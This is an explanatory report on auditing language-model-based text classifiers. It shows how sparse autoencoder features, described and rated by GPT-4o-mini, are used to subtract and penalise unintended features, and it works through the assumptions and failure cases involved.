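# Using a language model's own representations to build readable features for auditing a classifier

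## Background: classifiers built on language-model representations

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or legitimate, toxic or harmless, pneumonia or some other illness. Older classifiers used properties that people could list, such as how often each word occurs. Many newer ones use the numbers that a large language model computes internally as it processes the text. This often makes them more accurate, but people can't tell from looking at the numbers which properties of the text a classifier relies on, so they can't easily stop it from relying on a particular one. Since about 2023, researchers have used a tool called the sparse autoencoder to convert these numbers into a much longer list of features, many of which people can name. They hope this will let developers check each feature a classifier uses and rule out those it shouldn't.

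### A classifier for toxic chat messages

*Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that flags toxic messages to a chatbot. The researchers fed each message to Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open language model. The model processes text in 32 stages, called layers, and after each layer it holds a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). They kept the last token's vector at layer 16. That vector is the message's *representation*, also called its "embedding" or "activation". A layer's *latent space* is the space of all such vectors.

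The classifier proper is a logistic regression, about the simplest model there is:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta\cdot x+b)}}$$

Here $x$ is the representation, which has $D$ coordinates; $\theta$ holds one weight for each coordinate; and $b$ is a constant. The product $\theta\cdot x$ multiplies each coordinate by its weight and adds the results. The formula then converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the message is toxic. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ so that the outputs fit the labels people gave to example messages, and leaves the language model unchanged. Researchers call a small classifier like this a *probe*.

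Probes are popular because they need almost no extra computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a company that monitors its own chatbot already computes the probe's input vectors when it answers the user. Google DeepMind now uses probes to detect cyber-attack misuse in the public versions of Gemini.

Accuracy is a misleading measure of such a classifier because toxic messages are rare. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 real messages from the public demo of the Vicuna chatbot, and 7.1% were toxic. A classifier that never flagged anything would be right about 93% of the time. Researchers therefore use *precision* ($P$), the share of flagged messages that are toxic, and *recall* ($R$), the share of toxic messages that are flagged. The *F1 score* combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is closer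 to the lower of the two. On these messages, OpenAI's moderation tool had 84.3% precision but only 11.7% recall, for an F1 of 20.6%. By contrast, *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 83% to 99% on three benchmarks of harmful content for small classifiers trained on the internal vectors of Llama-3.1-8B.

F1 depends on the threshold, the probability above which the classifier flags a message, but the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. The AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic message higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

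Both scores hold only for the data used to measure them. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it meets later, and the shift from older toxicity datasets to chatbot traffic is severe. Lin and colleagues trained the same small language model on several datasets separately and tested each version on their ToxicChat messages. Training on Jigsaw, a standard collection of toxic comments, gave an F1 of 28.4%, and pooling six older datasets gave 42.7%. The best single dataset of the six was ConvAbuse, a set of conversations with chatbots, at 51.6%. Training on ToxicChat itself gave 72.1%. People on social media mostly state their views outright, whereas chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, so a politely worded request can be toxic.

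A shift in the data is especially damaging to a classifier that has learned a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. In medical records, for example, a hospital's name may correlate with a diagnosis for reasons unrelated to the patient's symptoms. When the task is to spot harmful requests, alarming vocabulary is the obvious candidate. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for such requests beat word-based classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful. A probe that had partly learned "sounds harmful" would be expected to make these errors, though the error rate alone does not identify the cue. The same work found that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. AUC would not reveal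 this problem.

Other cues may predict the label well but be off limits under rules on fairness and privacy. These include *sensitive attributes*, such as gender or ethnicity, and details that identify a person. Wu and colleagues call both kinds of cue *unintended features*, a term for anything the developers do not want the classifier to use.

### Why a column of word counts can go and a coordinate cannot

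Removing an unintended feature from a classifier on word counts is easy because the input has one column for each word in the vocabulary, containing the number of times the word occurs. The model has one weight per word for each class (O'Connor, 2024, *Logistic Regression for Text Classification*). Hand-made features work in the same way. *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of a film review with six features, including the number of positive words (three, with a weight of 2.5 each), the number of negative words (two, with a weight of −5.0 each) and the presence of "no" (with a weight of −1.2). The weighted sum is 0.833, which the logistic formula turns into a 70% probability that the review is favourable.

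Suppose the developer decides that "no" should not count. Deleting its column removes the −1.2, which raises the sum to 2.033 and the probability to 88%. Because the column represents only that word, the developer knows what the deletion removes. The developer would normally retrain the other weights afterwards.

Deleting a feature removes its direct influence on a classifier but can leave an indirect one. Wu and colleagues imagine a job recommendation system whose developers have deleted the applicant's gender. If the input still includes the applicant's name, and that name is Alice, the classifier can recover most of the deleted information.

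The coordinates of a language model's representation have no names, and most could not be given any. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a *polysemantic* neuron in a small language model, one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Wu and colleagues make the same point about the coordinates of the vectors that classifiers use. Deleting such a coordinate would remove a little of the information about Korean, citations and web requests. Most of the information about Korean would remain, because it is spread over many other coordinates.

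### Concepts as directions

If single coordinates are the wrong unit, a natural replacement is a direction, which is a fixed vector $w$ in the latent space that can combine all the coordinates in any proportion. The dot product $w\cdot x$ with a text's representation $x$ then measures how strongly the concept is present in the text. A single coordinate is a direction that runs along one axis, but nothing in a language model's training requires its concepts to line up with the axes.

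Directions also allow a model to represent more concepts than it has coordinates, an idea known as *superposition*. This would be impossible if all the concepts occurred together, but any one text involves very few of them. Wu and colleagues count two concepts, "dangerous item" and "inquiry", in the question "How can I build a bomb?"

A simple example of superposition has three concepts represented in two coordinates, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If a text contains only the first concept, at strength 1, the dot products of its vector with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative values to zero gives exactly the right reading. If the text contains the first two concepts, each at strength 1, both read ½ and the third reads −1, so the reading identifies the correct two at half their true strength. If it contains all three at that strength, their vectors sum to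 zero and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works when few concepts are active at once, and errors appear as more of them coincide. A space with thousands of coordinates has room for far more directions that are nearly perpendicular, and so interfere much less than these three do.

This hypothesis about language models has a good deal of evidence behind it but is not fully established. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether a model is really composed of such features or the features are only a convenient description of it. Other work examines concepts that seem to need a plane or a curved surface. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, discusses these concepts as a limit on any method that looks for single directions.

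### The sparse autoencoder

Suppose the hypothesis is roughly right. The task is then to find the directions without knowing in advance what any of them mean. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small neural network that learns them from a large collection of representations. It has two halves. The encoder turns a representation $x$ into a list $a$ of $C$ activations, where $C$ is much larger than $D$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

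$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x+b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x}=b_{\mathrm{dec}}+\sum_{c=1}^{C}a_c\,w_c$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $w_c$ is a learned direction, and $a_c$ is how strongly that direction is active on the text. Together they make up one *feature*. Wu and colleagues use a simpler version that reuses the decoder's directions in the encoder and omits the constants, so $a_c$ is $w_c\cdot x$ with negative values set to zero.

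Training minimises

$$L=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{c=1}^{C}a_c$$

over the whole collection. The first term is the reconstruction error. On its own it would settle very little, since with more directions than coordinates there are endlessly many ways to rebuild the same vector. The second term charges for every unit of activation, and $\lambda$ sets the price, so the network learns to rebuild each vector from a few active features. (Bricken and colleagues hold every $w_c$ at length one. Otherwise the network could dodge the charge by making the activations tiny and the directions long.)

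The sparsity penalty also pushes down the activations of features that should be strong. The *Top-K* variant avoids this by dropping the penalty. It keeps the $K$ largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. Wu and colleagues set $K$ to 20 and $C$ to 65,536, so their autoencoder has 16 features for every coordinate of the original vector and uses at most 20 features on any one text.

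Some features, called *dead* features, never activate. They tend to stay dead because a feature with zero activation contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so training doesn't correct it. Bricken and colleagues revived theirs by periodically resetting them to match data that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly. A feature can also activate on general text but never on the texts for a particular task. When Wu and colleagues took an autoencoder trained on a broad mix of chatbot queries and ran it on their toxicity data, 29,498 of the 65,536 features never activated, which is why they add a second round of training on the task's own texts.

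Before that second round, the same autoencoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 0.45 on the toxicity data. On the usual definition, where 1 is the error from always guessing the average vector, nearly half of the variation between messages was missing from $\hat{x}$. A classifier trained on $x$ can use whatever the autoencoder left out, and an auditor will not find that information even by going through all 65,536 features.

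The loss also depends only on how accurate the reconstruction is and how few parts it uses, not on what the parts mean. Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that whether the parts match the concepts the model actually uses is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

### How a feature gets its description

Training produces a list of 65,536 unnamed directions. To find out what feature $c$ responds to, researchers run many texts through the model and collect the ones on which the feature is most active. They then look for what these texts have in common. There are too many features to do this by hand, so a language model does it.

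Wu and colleagues took the ten most activating passages for each feature, each at most 32 tokens long, and asked GPT-4o-mini to summarise their shared pattern or answer "Cannot Tell". In a separate conversation, they asked it to check whether its summary fitted the passages. One feature's passages included "can you help me find my boss's home" and "trying to get a senator's home", and GPT-4o-mini described the feature as a request for help in locating someone's home. For another feature, all ten passages were the single word "According", and the description was short.

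Other features are harder to interpret. One feature's passages break off mid-phrase: "Crazy Glue to fix a chipped fing", "How do I paint fing", "Can I save dried out". GPT-4o-mini described them as being about repairing items, particularly with Crazy Glue, and about painting or saving dried-out materials. A human reader would probably complete the phrases with fingernails and nail polish, which would account for all three. The feature is irrelevant to toxicity under either reading, but it shows why Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a feature's description as a hypothesis that still needs testing on other texts.

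### Building a classifier and explaining one

Named features can serve two purposes. One is to build a new classifier. A developer can train it *on* the features, using the activations $a$ as input instead of $x$. This gives a feature probe (a raw probe uses $x$), and its input columns have names, as they did with word counts. Or the developer can train *against* some of the features, as Wu and colleagues do. The classifier still takes the language model's vector $x$ as input, but training penalises it for relying on directions that someone has marked as unintended.

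The other purpose is to explain a classifier that already exists. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the internal vectors of language models that had already been trained to classify text. To measure a feature's effect, they set its activation to zero, ran the rest of the model on the altered vector, and recorded how often the label flipped and how much the probabilities changed. They report each measure averaged over all texts and averaged over only the texts where the feature is active. The two averages can differ greatly. For example, if a feature is active in 1% of texts and removing it flips the label in all of them, its flip rate is 1% over all texts and 100% over the texts where it is active.

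Lamsiyah and colleagues note that features can be useful in a classifier without showing what the original model computes. A probe trained on features is a new model, and it may reach the same labels as the original through a different computation. Errors are also harder to notice when explaining an existing classifier than when building one. A developer who penalises the wrong features may see the classifier do worse on new data, but an auditor's wrong account of an existing classifier doesn't change its performance, so the auditor gets no such signal.

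## The method: describe the features, judge them, and penalise their use

Wu and colleagues use the named features only to settle what their classifier must avoid. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Train a Top-K sparse autoencoder on the representations of about 711,000 general chatbot queries.
2. Continue training it on the texts of the task, and make the features that never activate on those texts rebuild what the other features miss.
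3. For each feature, collect the ten short spans of text that activate it most.
4. Have a language model summarise the spans, check the summary, and rate the feature's relevance to the task against a guideline that people wrote. Features with low ratings become the unintended features.
5. Subtract the unintended features from each text's representation.
6. Train a logistic regression on the result, with an added penalty for weights that point along an unintended feature.

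The method uses the human labels on the example texts only in the last step. The model that rates a feature's relevance is given the feature's apparent meaning, but not how well the feature predicts the label. This suits a method that targets shortcuts, because shortcuts predict the label and would pass any test of predictive value. A drawback is that the penalty also applies to irrelevant features that the classifier would have ignored.

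Wu and colleagues applied the procedure to three tasks: detecting toxic chat messages, predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer (*reward modelling*), and telling pneumonia from an upper respiratory tract infection in conversations between patients and doctors.

### Training the autoencoder twice

The general queries came from six public collections of chatbot conversations and instructions. After removing duplicates, Wu and colleagues had about 113 million tokens for training and 12 million for validation. They made five passes over the training set. They chose layer 16 of Mistral because an ordinary classifier had done best there.

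Wu and colleagues justify using 65,536 features with a scaling law from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), but they seem to have inverted it. Gao and colleagues, who trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's internal vectors, found that the number of tokens an autoencoder needs grows roughly as the number of features to the power 0.6 for a small model and 0.65 for GPT-4. Wu and colleagues instead have the number of features growing as the number of tokens to the power 0.5978, the exponent that turns 113 million tokens into about 65,000 features. Doubling the features takes about one and a half times as many tokens under the original law and about three times as many under the inverted one. The number 65,536 may still be a good choice, but it doesn't follow from the law.

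The second round of training deals with features that are dead on the task's texts. Let $r=x-\hat{x}$ be the *residual*, the part of a representation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. The loss for this round is

$$L_{\text{fine-tune}}=L_{\mathrm{SAE}}+\alpha\,\Big\lVert r-\sum_{c\in T}\tilde a_c\,w_c\Big\rVert^2$$

$L_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ is the ordinary reconstruction error. $T$ contains the 20 dead features whose directions best match $x$, $\tilde a_c$ is how strongly dead feature $c$ would respond to $x$ if it could activate, and $w_c$ is its direction. The constant $\alpha$, which Wu and colleagues set to 0.1, gives this second task less weight than the first. Dead features now contribute to the reconstruction, and training moves their directions towards whatever the live features leave out.

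The added term comes from Gao and colleagues, who used it to keep features alive during ordinary training. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their features died. With this term and an encoder that starts as a copy of the decoder, only 7% were dead in their largest autoencoder. They count a feature as dead if it stays inactive for 10 million tokens of general text. Wu and colleagues use a looser standard, counting a feature as dead if it stays inactive when they run the task's whole dataset through the autoencoder at the start of each pass. A feature that responds to recipes could therefore work well on general text but count as dead on a collection of harmful requests, and the second round may then give it a new meaning.

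The gain is large, especially for toxicity:

| Task | Inactive features before | Inactive features after | Reconstruction error before | Reconstruction error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 29,498 | 12,185 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Reward modelling | 27,796 | 15,860 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Diagnosis | 33,985 | 25,056 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The medical dataset has only 529 conversations, so Wu and colleagues made 40 passes over its training texts instead of five, in batches of eight and with a much lower learning rate. Even so, 38% of the features never activate on this dataset. On every task, the features leave 23% to 34% of the variation between texts uncaptured.

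*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) warns that retraining the whole autoencoder may degrade its existing features. It proposes instead freezing the general autoencoder, training a second one to predict only the first one's residual on the new domain, and adding their outputs. The risk is less serious for a classifier because Wu and colleagues write their descriptions after the second round of training, so the descriptions match the features as changed by that training. But each task then has its own version of the autoencoder, which needs a new set of descriptions. With a frozen general autoencoder, a developer could describe the general features once and reuse those descriptions for every later task.

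### Describing a feature and rating its relevance

After the second round, 53,351 features are active somewhere in the toxicity data. Each may need one request to a language model for a summary, another to check it and a third to rate it, which comes to about 160,000 requests for a single task.

The spans come from the task's training texts. For toxicity, these are from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of conversations with chatbots. Wu and colleagues treat the part made up of attempts to provoke harmful answers as toxic and the part made up of ordinary requests for help as harmless. Many spans break off in the middle of a word, probably because each span ends at the token where the feature activates. Wu and colleagues therefore tell GPT-4o-mini to pay most attention to the last few words. They also set its temperature to 0, so that it picks the most likely next token each time and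 the same spans should give the same summary.

GPT-4o-mini then receives the summary, the spans and the guideline, and answers "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No" to whether the feature could help judge the text. The toxicity guideline follows the safety categories that Meta published with its Llama 3 models. It lists signs that a user, for example, intends a crime, wants private information about someone, demeans people for characteristics such as race or disability, or is considering self-harm. A feature needs to match only one of these signs. The helpfulness guideline for reward modelling lists clear and polite language, correct answers to hard questions, and knowledge of the world. The diagnosis guideline lists symptoms such as fever, cough and a sore throat.

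Many ratings are easy. For example, one feature's spans include "Can you help me steal diamonds from a" and "I want to rob a Chevron", and GPT-4o-mini rated the feature relevant to toxicity. In the reward-modelling task, it rated a feature for the phrase "over the" as irrelevant.

A feature about air travel is less clear. Six of its ten spans concern taking bombs or weapons onto a plane, but the others include a question about fees for checked bags and one about whether to report a man who looks suspicious. GPT-4o-mini described the feature as security concerns related to air travel and rated it "Yes", so the classifier can use it without penalty. "Probably" would also have been defensible, because the feature seems to be at least partly about a topic, and a classifier that relies on a topic may flag harmless messages that resemble harmful ones.

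A wrong summary can also produce a wrong rating. One reward-modelling feature has spans that mention a Japanese mayonnaise, the Ugandan dish katogo, the video game Diablo II, a George Harrison song and the Goldberg Variations. GPT-4o-mini summarised these as references to diverse cultural items. Since the guideline credits worldwide knowledge, it rated the feature relevant to helpfulness, and Wu and colleagues present this as a success. Yet most of the spans break off inside or just after a name ("pieces called Goldberg Vari", "model name, for example the 901"). The feature may respond to names and titles of any kind, which would make it a very weak sign of whether a reply is helpful. We can't tell from ten spans which reading is right, and the rating step doesn't consider the second because it receives the first as the feature's name.

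### Which model does the interpreting

Wu and colleagues call their method "self-regularization" because, as they present it, the same language model supplies the representations and judges the descriptions of its own features. In their experiments, however, Mistral-7B-Instruct supplied the representations, while GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries, checked them and rated their relevance. The experiments are therefore evidence about how well GPT-4o-mini interprets text spans. They do not show whether Mistral, a small model even for 2025, could have done the same job.

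The word "self" would be misleading even if Mistral had done all the work. It would have received ten fragments of text and a guideline, as any outside reader would, without access to activations. (Researchers have separately trained models that do take activations as input, but those are a different tool.) The method needs a model that is good at spotting what ten fragments have in common, not one with insight into itself. A developer can replace the model that reads the fragments with a better one at any time without changing the underlying language model.

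*Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (Shin and Kim, 2026) divides the work in the same way. Shin and Kim extracted 12,288 features from E5, a model that turns a sentence into a vector for search. They discarded features whose directions were too similar to those of others, reasoning that well-separated directions are more likely to stand for separate concepts. E5 doesn't write text, so they used GPT-4o-mini to label the remaining features from the ten sentences that activated each one most, with the option of answering "Unlabelable".

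A feature can pass that geometric filter and still mix several meanings. One of Shin and Kim's features responds to "Ajax", whether the word refers to the Dutch football club, a British warship or the hero of the Trojan War. The label is accurate, but suppose a developer is building a classifier for sports news and asks whether this feature is relevant. It is relevant only when the text is about football. Because the procedure allows only one answer per feature, a more capable reader would recognise the problem sooner but could not give a better answer.

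### What people still decide

People have to write the guideline and choose the rating below which a feature counts as unintended, however good the reader is. Wu and colleagues give two different rules for this cutoff. In the main text, a feature with a clear meaning is unintended unless its rating is "Yes", but in Appendix C.2 it is unintended only if its rating is lower than "Probably". A feature rated "Probably" is therefore unintended under the first rule but not the second, so anyone who repeats the experiment has to pick one.

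Other papers set the threshold for relevance differently. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses nearly the same method to plan synthetic training data, including the ten spans of at most 32 tokens and GPT-4o-mini. It treats a feature as irrelevant only if its rating is below "Maybe", and it adds a human check of the annotations. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies the idea to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, for the task of recognising birds when the scenery behind them is a shortcut. GPT-5-mini rated 4,096 directions in the model from 1 to 5 for how closely each related to "background" or "location", and the method removed those that scored 3 or more.

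| Source of the rule | What the language model rates | What counts as unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, main text | Relevance to the task | "Probably", "Maybe" or "No" |
| Wu and colleagues, Appendix C.2 | Relevance to the task | "Maybe" or "No" |
| *Less is Enough* | Relevance to the task | Below "Maybe" |
| *From Weights to Concepts* | Relation to background or location | 3, 4 or 5 out of 5 |

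The question given to the language model is also different in the bird experiment, and this probably matters more than the exact cut-off. There, the researchers name an unwanted concept and remove whatever relates to it, so a shortcut nobody thought of stays in. Wu and colleagues name what is wanted and remove any readable feature that doesn't clearly qualify. Their rule can catch a shortcut nobody anticipated, such as the word "According", but it will also discard useful information whenever the guideline is incomplete.

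The largest of these decisions is what counts as "unintended". Wu and colleagues present the method as a way to address fairness and privacy as well as accuracy, but in all three experiments they define an unintended feature as one without a clear connection in meaning to the task. They do not separately test whether a feature is sensitive. A hospital might decide not to use a patient's age, for example, even though age could bear on a diagnosis of pneumonia. A test of relevance alone would not flag it. A developer who wants to exclude sensitive attributes has to write a guideline that explicitly covers them.

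GPT-4o-mini answers "Cannot Tell" when a feature has no clear meaning. Under the rule in the main text, such a feature doesn't count as unintended, so the classifier may keep using it. Treating these features as unintended would be safer for an auditor, who would rather not approve features nobody can interpret, but it would discard much more information.

### Subtracting the features and penalising the weights

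Once the list of unintended features is fixed, the rest is arithmetic. Let $W_-$ be the matrix that has the direction of each unintended feature as one of its columns. With Mistral's vectors it has 4,096 rows. Wu and colleagues replace each representation $x$ with

$$x_+=x-\sigma(x\,W_-)\,W_-^{\top}$$

The product $xW_-$ is a list of dot products, one for each unintended feature. Applying $\sigma$ sets the negative ones to zero, and the resulting values are the activations. Multiplying these by $W_-^{\top}$, the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, scales each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the resulting vectors. The formula then subtracts this sum from $x$.

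Everything else in $x$ stays, including the part that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Shin and Kim instead set the unwanted activations to zero and rebuild the vector from the remaining features, which also removes the unexplained part. They lose little, because their features account for 93% of the variation. On the toxicity data, their method would lose 23% of the variation even after the second round of training. Subtracting from the original vector avoids this loss, but it lets the classifier use information that no description covers.

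The classifier is a logistic regression $f$ with weights $\theta$, and training minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{CLF}}=L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(y,f(x_+)\big)+\beta\,\lVert\theta\,W_-\rVert_1$$

Here $y$ is the correct label. The *cross-entropy* $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to that label, averaged over the training texts. It is 0.01 for a probability of 99% and 0.69 for a probability of 50%. The product $\theta W_-$ lists the dot products between the classifier's weights and each unintended direction. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Wu and colleagues got their best reward-modelling score with $\beta=3$, and values from 0.75 to 6 did about as well.

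A two-coordinate example illustrates both steps. Suppose the direction $(1,0)$ stands for toxic intent and $(0,1)$ for an irrelevant word. A toxic message has the representation $x=(3,2)$, and the classifier has weights $\theta=(1,\,0.5)$ and no constant term.

- Before any correction, the score is $1\times3+0.5\times2=4$, which the logistic formula turns into a probability of 98%. The irrelevant word supplies a quarter of the score.
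- The word's activation is $x\cdot(0,1)=2$. Subtracting $2\times(0,1)$ gives $x_+=(3,0)$. The score falls to 3 and the probability to 95%, for a cross-entropy of 0.05.
- The dot product of $\theta$ with $(0,1)$ is 0.5. With $\beta=3$, the penalty adds 1.5 to the loss, for a total of 1.55.

If the weights change to $(1,0)$, the score on $x_+$ is still 3 and the cross-entropy is still 0.05, but the penalty is zero. Training therefore pushes the second weight towards zero.

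For this message, the subtraction had already removed the word's effect on the score, but the penalty makes a difference for a message such as $x=(3,-2)$. Its dot product with $(0,1)$ is negative, so the activation is zero and nothing is subtracted. With weights $(1,\,0.5)$, the second coordinate lowers the score from 3 to 2. The penalty prevents this because it acts on the weights, which are the same for every text, and applies to negative dot products as well as positive ones.

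Another reason Wu and colleagues give for the penalty is that it should also affect features the language model failed to flag. Suppose a feature close in meaning to the irrelevant word has the direction $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and a mistaken rating of "Yes". A classifier that puts its weight along that direction, with $\theta=(0.6,\,0.8)$, incurs a penalty of $3\times0.8=2.4$ even though the feature isn't on the list. The penalty would be the same if the feature were one the classifier ought to use.

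The penalty is a substitute for something more direct. Research on fair classifiers already had a way to limit indirect influence like that of the name Alice in the job recommendation system. It penalises the covariance between an unwanted attribute and the classifier's output, that is, the extent to which the two rise and fall together across the training data. Measuring this requires a good estimate of the attribute's average, and most features of a sparse autoencoder are active too rarely to provide one. If a feature is active in a share $p$ of texts, and its strength when active has standard deviation $s$, Wu and colleagues calculate the number of texts needed to estimate its average strength to within $d$ as

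$$n=\frac{1}{p}\left(\frac{1.96\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

at 95% confidence. For a feature active in 1% of texts and a margin of a tenth of a standard deviation, this is $19.6^2/0.01$, or 38,416 texts. The entire medical dataset would contain about five texts with such a feature. The requirement depends heavily on the margin, and doubling the margin cuts the number to 9,604, which a larger dataset could supply. For features much rarer than one text in a hundred, though, the difficulty is real.

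The penalty on $\theta W_-$ avoids the problem because it requires no texts, only the classifier's weights and the directions that the autoencoder has already learned. For the same reason, it doesn't measure which features occur together in real texts, so the classifier can use an applicant's name as a proxy for a deleted gender.

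## What the mathematics guarantees and what it assumes

The penalty offers one exact guarantee. If the classifier's weights $\theta$ have a dot product of zero with a feature's direction $w$, then for any amount $t$

$$\theta\cdot(x+t\,w)=\theta\cdot x+t\,(\theta\cdot w)=\theta\cdot x$$

Moving the classifier's input along $w$ therefore never changes its score for any text, even one unlike anything in the training data. This result is about a direction in the latent space. A developer who wants to use it to answer a question such as whether the classifier uses gender has to make six assumptions.

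| Assumption | What goes wrong if it is false |
|---|---|
| The concept is a direction | Penalising one direction leaves the rest of the concept available |
| The autoencoder finds the directions that matter | A missing feature can't go on the unintended list, so the classifier may use it freely |
| Each feature has one meaning | A penalty discards useful information along with the unwanted kind, and sparing the feature keeps both |
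| The description states that meaning | The language model rates the wrong concept |
| The relevance judgement is right | An unwanted feature escapes the penalty, or a useful one incurs it |
| A small overlap between the weights and a feature means little reliance | The classifier's output depends on the concept although the penalty is close to zero |

All six assumptions have to hold for the same feature. If each held for 90% of features, independently of the others, all six would hold for only 53%. The assumptions about meanings, descriptions and judgements have to be tested by experiment, and the "Ajax" and mayonnaise features are examples of how they can fail. The other three are more open to mathematical analysis.

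### Directions, and whether an autoencoder finds them

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong hypothesis, that language models represent all features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features this way. Counterexamples refute the strong version. For instance, Mistral 7B represents the days of the week on a circle, which takes two directions to describe.

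This could matter for diagnosis, where Wu and colleagues give the appointment date as an example of an unintended feature. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle, starting with Monday at the far right, and the classifier is forbidden to use the horizontal direction, the vertical coordinate still has a different value for each day. A single weight on that coordinate separates Tuesday to Thursday from Friday to Sunday. An autoencoder might cover the circle with several features, but then all of them would have to be on the list of forbidden features.

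The weak hypothesis is probably true but doesn't help much, since it leaves open whether gender at layer 16 is one of the concepts represented linearly. Lee and colleagues argue that such a claim is meaningful only for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. They cite a model trained on the board game Othello, in which linear probes distinguished black pieces from white with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but "my piece" from "your piece" with 99%. The model represented the board linearly, but in terms of who owned each piece rather than its colour, which people would try first. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the strong hypothesis is almost certainly false for language models, but that directions approximate many concepts well enough to be useful.

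Even when every concept is a direction, the autoencoder may give the wrong strengths for the concepts in a text. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the simple kind that Wu and colleagues use, in which the encoder and decoder share their directions. One of its examples has three concepts in two coordinates, with directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. A text contains them at strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two point opposite ways and partly cancel, so the text's representation is $(0.5,\,0.2)$. An autoencoder that has learned exactly the right directions gives activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second concept ranks below the first despite being twice as strong, and the third is not detected.

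The reconstruction in this example is perfect, so the reconstruction error would not reveal the problem. The method uses a feature's activations to choose which texts GPT-4o-mini reads to describe the feature and to set how much of the feature to subtract, so both steps go wrong. The penalty is unaffected because it uses only the directions.

Cui and colleagues prove that an autoencoder recovers the true strengths of concepts when they are so rare that hardly any text contains more than one. They also prove that this solution is unique if the autoencoder has exactly as many features as there are concepts, but nobody knows that number for a real model. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a more general result about when the data determine the features, but it also assumes a limit on the number of features in each data point. Real texts are not so sparse, and even the short question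 about building a bomb contained two concepts by Wu and colleagues' count.

### A proxy that costs nothing

The remaining assumption is that a small overlap means little reliance. The three worked examples below test it. They are original to this report, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

Suppose a hiring classifier receives three coordinates: skill, gender (1 for a woman and 0 for a man) and a hobby (1 for applicants who have it and 0 for those who don't). Their directions are perpendicular. Half the applicants are women, and skill has the same distribution in both groups, but 90% of the women have the hobby and only 10% of the men do. The unintended list includes gender but not the hobby.

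The weights $(1,0,1)$ have no overlap with the gender direction $(0,1,0)$, so they incur no penalty. But the hobby adds 0.9 to the average woman's score and 0.1 to the average man's, a difference of 0.8. Suppose half of each group has a skill of 1 and the other half 0, independently of hobby, and the classifier accepts everyone who scores at least 1. It then accepts 95% of the women and 55% of the men.

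*Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) uses a test for this kind of disparity that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports. One group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the other's. Here the ratio is 58%.

The guarantee still holds, since changing the gender coordinate alone would change no one's score. What the overlap leaves out is how the coordinates vary together. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the representations, the covariance between a linear reading of a concept, $w\cdot x$, and the classifier's score, $\theta\cdot x$, is

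$$\mathrm{Cov}(w\cdot x,\ \theta\cdot x)=w^{\top}\Sigma\,\theta$$

The penalty uses $w^{\top}\theta$, which is the same expression without $\Sigma$. The two expressions are equal for all directions only if every coordinate has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. *MidSteer* (2026) relies on the same condition to prove that deleting a concept's direction also removes the concept's covariance with the data. In the hiring example, the overlap $w^{\top}\theta$ is 0 but the covariance is 0.2.

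Wu and colleagues' rule is stricter than the example. It penalises every readable feature that isn't clearly relevant to the task, which would probably include a hobby. But it could miss a proxy that looks relevant. An unbroken employment record might well get a "Yes" for relevance to a hiring task, although parental leave makes it differ between men and women.

### A list long enough to cover the space

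A strict rule has its own drawback. Under it, the list of unintended directions probably spans the whole space, in which case every nonzero weight vector overlaps with at least one of them. Mistral's representations have 4,096 coordinates, so 4,096 linearly independent directions are enough to span the space. That is fewer than 8% of the toxicity autoencoder's 53,351 active features.

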